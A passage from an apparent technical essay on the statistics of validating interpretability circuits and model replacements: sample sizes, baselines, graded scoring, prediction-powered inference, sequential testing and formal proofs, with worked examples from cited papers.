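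Researchers can account for the uncertainty from the task examples by bootstrapping the 40 sequences and rescoring the candidate and every random circuit on each resample. If the share of random circuits that the candidate beats ranges from 85% to 100% across resamples, the test has not shown that the candidate beats 90% of them on the task in general.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, provide a good example of how much a test can show when the real result beats every random draw. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and measured how the number of each affected its preference between two unrelated answer words. They then searched for a small set of attention heads responsible for the effect. To test the result, they repeated the whole search 99 times, each time randomly swapping the labels "many Bs" and "few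 Bs" within matched pairs of prompts. No shuffled run scored as high as the real one.

The p-value is $(1+0)/(99+1)$, or 1%, the lowest that 99 draws can give. If the real labels were no different from shuffled ones, the real run would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it would come first 1% of the time. That does not mean that at most 1% of shuffled runs would match its score. The 95% interval for that share runs from 0 to $1-0.025^{1/99}$, or 3.7%. (The 3/n rule gives 3.0%, because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side.)

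The number of different prompts also matters here. Li and colleagues arranged the symbols in four ways, but three of these allowed only one string for each count. Running the same string 96 times adds no information about other strings, so they could apply the shuffling test only to the fourth arrangement, where the order was random.

### Are random circuits too weak a rival?

Most random circuits leave out something essential, so they perform badly and almost any sensible circuit beats them. The comparison is also unfair because researchers searched for the candidate but drew the others at random. Even in a network with random weights, a search for the most faithful circuit could find one that beats 90% of random circuits. Passing the sufficiency test therefore cannot rule out a dead-salmon result by itself.

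Repeating the search on randomised networks or shuffled labels removes that advantage, but the resulting baseline can still be easy to beat. In the test by Li and colleagues, a set of heads cannot score higher than the total effect of the symbol counts on the answer. Shuffling the labels cancels most of that effect. With 96 pairs, the evaluation size the paper uses elsewhere, typically only about a tenth would remain. No choice of heads could then come close to the real score, so the real score was almost certain to beat every shuffled score as long as the counts affected the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that these particular heads are the right ones.

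Their other comparisons are more informative. They drew random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, which rules out the possibility that any heads in those layers would have the same effect. Switching off the chosen heads removed 66% to 92% of the count effect, compared with 2% to 7% for the matched random sets. Eight heads chosen using only strings of symbols also mattered for a task in ordinary language, where the model had to judge which of two claims had more reports in its favour. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets and 15.2 for eight heads chosen on the language task itself.

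The full search had a much smaller advantage over simply ranking heads by their individual contribution and taking the top eight. It scored 0.006 to 0.039 higher across the four arrangements, on a combined score with a maximum of 1. Only one of these differences has a confidence interval (0.015 to 0.065), again because the other three arrangements had too few different prompts. There is strong evidence that heads of this kind matter, but only slight evidence that this exact set is better than a similar one.

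The number of held-out prompts a study needs also depends on the choice of rival. Suppose a circuit agrees with the full model on 93% of prompts and a random circuit agrees on 50%. If exactly one of the two circuits agrees with the model on half the prompts, about 20 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rival is instead a plausible circuit that agrees on 88% of prompts, and exactly one of the two agrees on 10% of prompts, the same chance requires about 310. A good rival could be the circuit with one important component swapped for another in the same layer, or a shortcut such as "output the first name".

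Some rival explanations match the model's behaviour on any number of prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network with an input $X$ of 0 or 1 and two internal components, $A$ and $B$, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Circuits with only $A$, only $B$, or both all reproduce the network's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

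Intervening on the components shows which circuit is correct. If researchers set $A$ to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ still outputs 0, so it is wrong. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components. A million ordinary prompts could not distinguish these circuits, but two well-chosen interventions can. In a large network, however, researchers may not know in advance which interventions to try.

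## What can be done when no more data can be had?

Some tasks have only a few dozen real examples, such as the recorded cases of a rare fault, and no rule for generating more. If a replacement agrees with the full model on all 40 available examples, its true disagreement rate could still be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence ($1-0.05^{1/40}$). Researchers can get more information from each example, save on labels or computing time, or occasionally prove a result instead of sampling, but each of these options adds an assumption or changes the claim.

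### Scoring by degree

Marking answers right or wrong discards information. A model that gives the right name a probability of 51% gets the same mark as one that gives it 99%. Miller considers a test on which the probability of the right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Marking one sampled answer per question gives a variance of 1/4, while using the probability itself as the score gives 1/12, so a third as many questions give the same standard error.

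The reduction in prompts needed can be much larger when two similar models answer the same prompts. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, the full model's probabilities are again evenly spread, and the replacement's probability differs from the full model's by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error changes which answer the replacement favours on about 4% of prompts. With that much churn, it takes about 850 prompts to show that the models' accuracies are within 2 points of each other, but only 54 to show the same for their average probabilities.

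However, those 54 prompts support a claim about probabilities rather than about how many answers are right. A 2-point drop on every prompt would turn a fifth of the answers from right to wrong if the probabilities were spread evenly between 45% and 55%, but none if they were all above 90%. The margin therefore needs its own justification in the units of the new score.

KL divergence has the advantage that errors on different prompts cannot cancel, but few people know what a divergence of 0.003 means. *Pinsker's inequality* converts it into a limit on differences in probability. If the average divergence is $L$ (in natural logarithms), the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens differ by at most $\sqrt{L/2}$ on average. A divergence of 0.003 therefore limits the average gap to 3.9 percentage points, and guaranteeing a limit of 2 points requires a divergence of at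 most 0.0008.

Converting a graded score back into right and wrong loses the benefit of grading. On benchmarks with graded scores, Kübler and colleagues found that a permutation test on the scores themselves detected degradation better than a test on the converted scores.

### Asking the same question many times

If a model has to write out its reasoning before it answers, there is no single probability to read. Researchers can instead sample several answers per question and average the marks. Let $\sigma^2$ be each model's prediction variance (the random variation in its answers to a fixed question), and $\omega^2$ the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' success rates. With $K$ answers from each model to each of $n$ questions, the minimum detectable effect is

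$$\delta^*=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+2\sigma^2/K}{n}}$$

In Miller's example, with 198 questions and $\sigma^2=1/6$, raising $K$ from 1 to 10 lowers the detectable effect from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Miller's value of $\omega^2=1/9$, which gives 13.2 and 7.5 points, is a slip. Each model's success rates have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5, so $\omega^2$ should be $2\times\frac1{12}\times(1-0.5)=\frac1{12}$. The last column below gives the results for two models whose success rates have a correlation of 0.95, as those of a model and a good replacement might.

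| Answers per question | Detectable effect, correlation 0.5 | Detectable effect, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points | 11.6 points |
| 2 | 10.0 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 6.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |

Sampling more answers per question stops helping once $2\sigma^2/K$ is small compared with $\omega^2$, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the test. Going from 10 answers to 100 nearly halves the detectable effect for the similar pair but lowers it by less than a point for the less similar pair, so repeated sampling is most useful when the replacement is good. It does not help circuit tests that involve no random sampling.

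Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the random variation. On true-or-false questions with evenly spread success rates, every rate above 50% becomes 100% and every rate below 50% becomes 0%. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it. The average can change too. If the success rates run from one third to 1, the new temperature alone raises accuracy from 67% to 75%.

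### Keeping only the examples likely to flip

Examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend dropping examples that are unlikely to flip. If all the flips fall in a share $s$ of the examples, keeping only that share makes the net difference and the churn $1/s$ times as large and leaves the test's power unchanged.

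They tried this on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions. They ran the uncompressed Llama-3.1 8B Instruct ten times on each question at a temperature of 0.3 and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They report removing 5,604 questions and keeping 6,807, which adds up to 379 more than the full set, but by either figure they removed nearly half the questions. The remaining questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit weights and 1,662 of the 1,864 caused by 8-bit attention.

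The reduced set no longer estimates ordinary accuracy, because it leaves out the easiest and hardest questions. If the removed questions added nothing to the net difference, a difference of 2 points on the full set would be about 3.5 points on the reduced one, and the margin would have to grow in proportion. But with 4-bit weights, 356 of the flips were among the removed questions. If those flips had all been in the same direction, they would have changed accuracy on the full set by 3 points, which is larger than many margins.

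A safer design also samples some of the "never flips" group and weights each group by its true size. This restores a valid estimate of the ordinary difference but loses most of the reduction in questions. With the 4-bit churn rates in the two groups, the best split between them needs only about a tenth fewer questions than simple random sampling.

This remedy saves computing time but does not make up for a shortage of examples. Someone with 40 examples gains no precision by discarding 20. It is useful when there is a large pool of candidate examples and each one is slow to run or to check by hand.

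The filter can also hide a wrong explanation. It keeps questions on which random noise changes the full model's answer, but a wrong explanation may fail on questions that are easy for the full model. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of IOI prompts, so the filter could remove nearly all of them, including the half on which the explanation "output the first name" gives the wrong answer.

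### A few trusted labels and many machine labels

Sometimes inputs are plentiful and only trustworthy labels are scarce. Suppose two models answer in free text and a person has to decide whether each pair of answers means the same thing. Another language model can judge thousands of pairs, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced in 2023, uses the machine's labels for precision and a small human-labelled sample to correct their bias. If $f_i$ is the machine's label for example $i$, $y_i$ the human's, and $S$ the set of $n$ examples that have both, the estimate is

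$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-f_i)$$

For example, a machine judge accepts 94% of 1,000 pairs as matching. On 50 pairs chosen at random, the judge accepts 48 and a person accepts 45. The judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too high on those pairs, so the corrected estimate is 88%.

A poor judge makes the correction noisy. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, adds a weight that the data determine, so that the method relies less on the machine labels when they are uninformative. With enough labels, the result is then essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. If $r$ is the correlation between human and machine labels, the combined data are worth about

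$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-r^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

human labels. With 50 human labels and 1,000 examples in all, that is 62 if $r^2$ is 0.2, 81 if it is 0.4 and 116 if it is 0.6. If every example already has a human label, the method adds nothing.

Arawjo tested the method in simulations with small samples and several kinds of biased judge. At an $r^2$ of 0.4, the method made the human labels as informative as about one and a half times as many used alone. At 0.2 the gain could be as small as 6%, and Arawjo advises against using a judge below that level. The method needs at least 15 human labels, and 30 are better. If the judge agrees perfectly with the human labels on a small sample, the method treats it as infallible, so Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary examples on which the judge errs, once in each direction.

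Real judges may not reach the required level. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences between two chatbots' answers. If there were only two possible verdicts and both were equally common, this agreement rate would give an $r^2$ of about 0.13. The paper trains classifiers to predict which of the judge's labels a human would agree with, so that the method can leave out the others.

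The guarantee holds only if researchers draw the labelled examples at random rather than picking the interesting ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for inference. Someone who adjusts the judge's prompt after seeing its mistakes on the labelled examples will underestimate its error on the rest.

Skipping the correction is worse than having few labels. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data in which a new prompt improves written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge scores longer answers higher and the new prompt makes answers shorter, so this bias almost cancels the improvement. On 60 examples, the judge's scores differ by −0.08 points (95% interval −1.15 to +0.98). An equivalence test with a margin of 1.2 points would pass, although the true difference is larger. With 15 human labels for each version,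 the corrected estimate is +1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). Many papers would cite the judge's agreement with the human labels, 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, as a reason to trust the judge.

### Testing as the examples arrive

New examples of a rare event may arrive over months. If someone reruns the test after each batch and stops when it passes, each extra look raises the chance of a false result. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has about a 25% chance of a false alarm if someone checks it at 20 evenly spaced points.

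A *sequential test* lets researchers check the result after every example. Suppose they want to show that a replacement agrees with the full model on more than 90% of examples, and they expect about 97%. They start with a score of 1. Each agreement multiplies the score by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. They claim success if the score ever reaches 20.

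If true agreement is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is $0.9\times\frac{0.97}{0.90}+0.1\times0.3=1$, and if agreement is lower, the average is below 1. The expected score therefore never rises above its starting value. By *Ville's inequality*, such a non-negative score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone checks it or when they stop.

The sequential test passes after 40 examples if there are no disagreements, after 58 if there is one, and after 75 if there are two. If true agreement is 97%, it has a 30% chance of passing by the 40th example, 51% by the 58th and 65% by the 75th. An ordinary test with the sample fixed in advance at 76 allows up to three disagreements and, at the same true agreement, has an 81% chance of passing. The sequential test often finishes sooner, but it is less likely to have passed by the time the fixed test would finish.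 Its main advantage is that researchers who run out of examples before it passes can wait for more and continue the same test.

The examples still have to come from a stable source. If spring cases are easier than autumn ones, a result from a test stopped in spring applies only to spring cases. The researchers must also choose each multiplier before seeing the examples they apply it to.

Combining sequential testing with machine labels needs extra care. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that earlier results do not affect what is labelled next. Recent extensions, including the paper's own method for ranking models, relax this assumption.

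### Proving agreement around chosen inputs

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without sampling them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably stay close to the full network throughout a small region around each of several chosen inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$. If $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ the circuit with everything else fixed, the guarantee is

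$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }z\text{ within }\epsilon\text{ of some }x_j$$

One method joins the circuit and the full network into a larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, then checks whether the gap between the two outputs can exceed $\delta$ for any input in the region. To find the circuit, the method starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

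For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the gap only at the chosen inputs, then used the verifier to test whether the resulting circuits also held throughout the region.

| Images | Components in the network | Average size of certified circuit | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
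| Small photographs | 72 filters | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

(The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but the network's layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.) The ordinary search took less than half a second and found slightly smaller circuits. Many of these matched the network on the chosen images but no longer did after a tiny change to those images.

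Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the ablation values. They require the circuit to stay close to the network for every set of values that the excluded components could take on inputs in the region, not just for zeros or averages. Circuits found with zeros or averages met this standard only 33% to 63% of the time. For networks this small, the method removes the arbitrary choice of ablation value.

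The guarantee is also narrow in other ways. Each circuit was certified around only three images of one class, or three runway images. For the digits, the guarantee covered changes of at most 0.01 to each input value, and a different person's handwriting changes many pixels by far more than that. When the limit was 0.05, the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so they hardly simplified the network. The proof also allowed the correct digit's logit to differ by up to 2 between the two models, so they might not choose the same digit.

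Extending the result to the rest of the task requires sampling again. Researchers could fix a circuit, draw 59 new images at random and try to certify the circuit around each. If every proof succeeded, they could be 95% confident that the proof would succeed around at least 95% of such images. Text adds another difficulty because sentences do not vary continuously, so most points in a region around a word's internal representation correspond to no word.

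### Proving accuracy over a whole task

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves results that cover every input of a task. The models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks. The dimensions given in the paper imply 8,320 parameters per model. GPT-2 small has about 15,000 times as many.

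The task has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its accuracy. This gave an average accuracy of 99.92% over 151 trained models. The shorter proofs use an explanation of how the models work: the head pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Where the explanation doesn't determine a value, the proof assumes the one that would lower accuracy most.

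| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The middle proof works because, in a model this simple, getting certain simpler sequences right guarantees getting the original sequence right. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input. If the model were instead tested on 63 random inputs and made no errors, that would show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 95.3%, and a model that is right 99.92% of the time would pass that test 95% of the time. The proof gives certainty rather than 95% confidence, but for a model that anyone can run with little compute, sampling gives almost as strong a result with very little work.

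Gross and colleagues found that proofs of similar length gave tighter guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. The guarantee concerns the model's accuracy, so a tight guarantee does not show that the explanation is the only one that would work.

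Larger models are harder to prove things about because small unexplained errors accumulate. The proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, even if in practice they mostly cancel. Even in a single-layer model, when Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee became worthless. A proof also covers only the inputs that somebody has specified exactly, which is rarely possible for a task known from a few dozen real cases.

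### What to report instead of equivalence

If none of these remedies applies, researchers should report how large a difference the data can rule out. Suppose that, of 40 examples, only the full model gets two right, only the replacement gets one right, and the two models agree on the rest. With the Bonett–Price correction, the 90% interval for the replacement's accuracy minus the full model's runs from −11.1 to +6.4 points. The smallest margin the data support is therefore 11.1 points, and churn is below 18.3% with 95% confidence.

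The researchers can then report that the two models differed on 3 of 40 examples and that a loss of up to 11.1 points remains possible. If they had declared a 5-point margin in advance, they should add that they did not show equivalence within it. They should also publish both models' answers to every example, so that anyone who later finds more examples can add them to the first 40.
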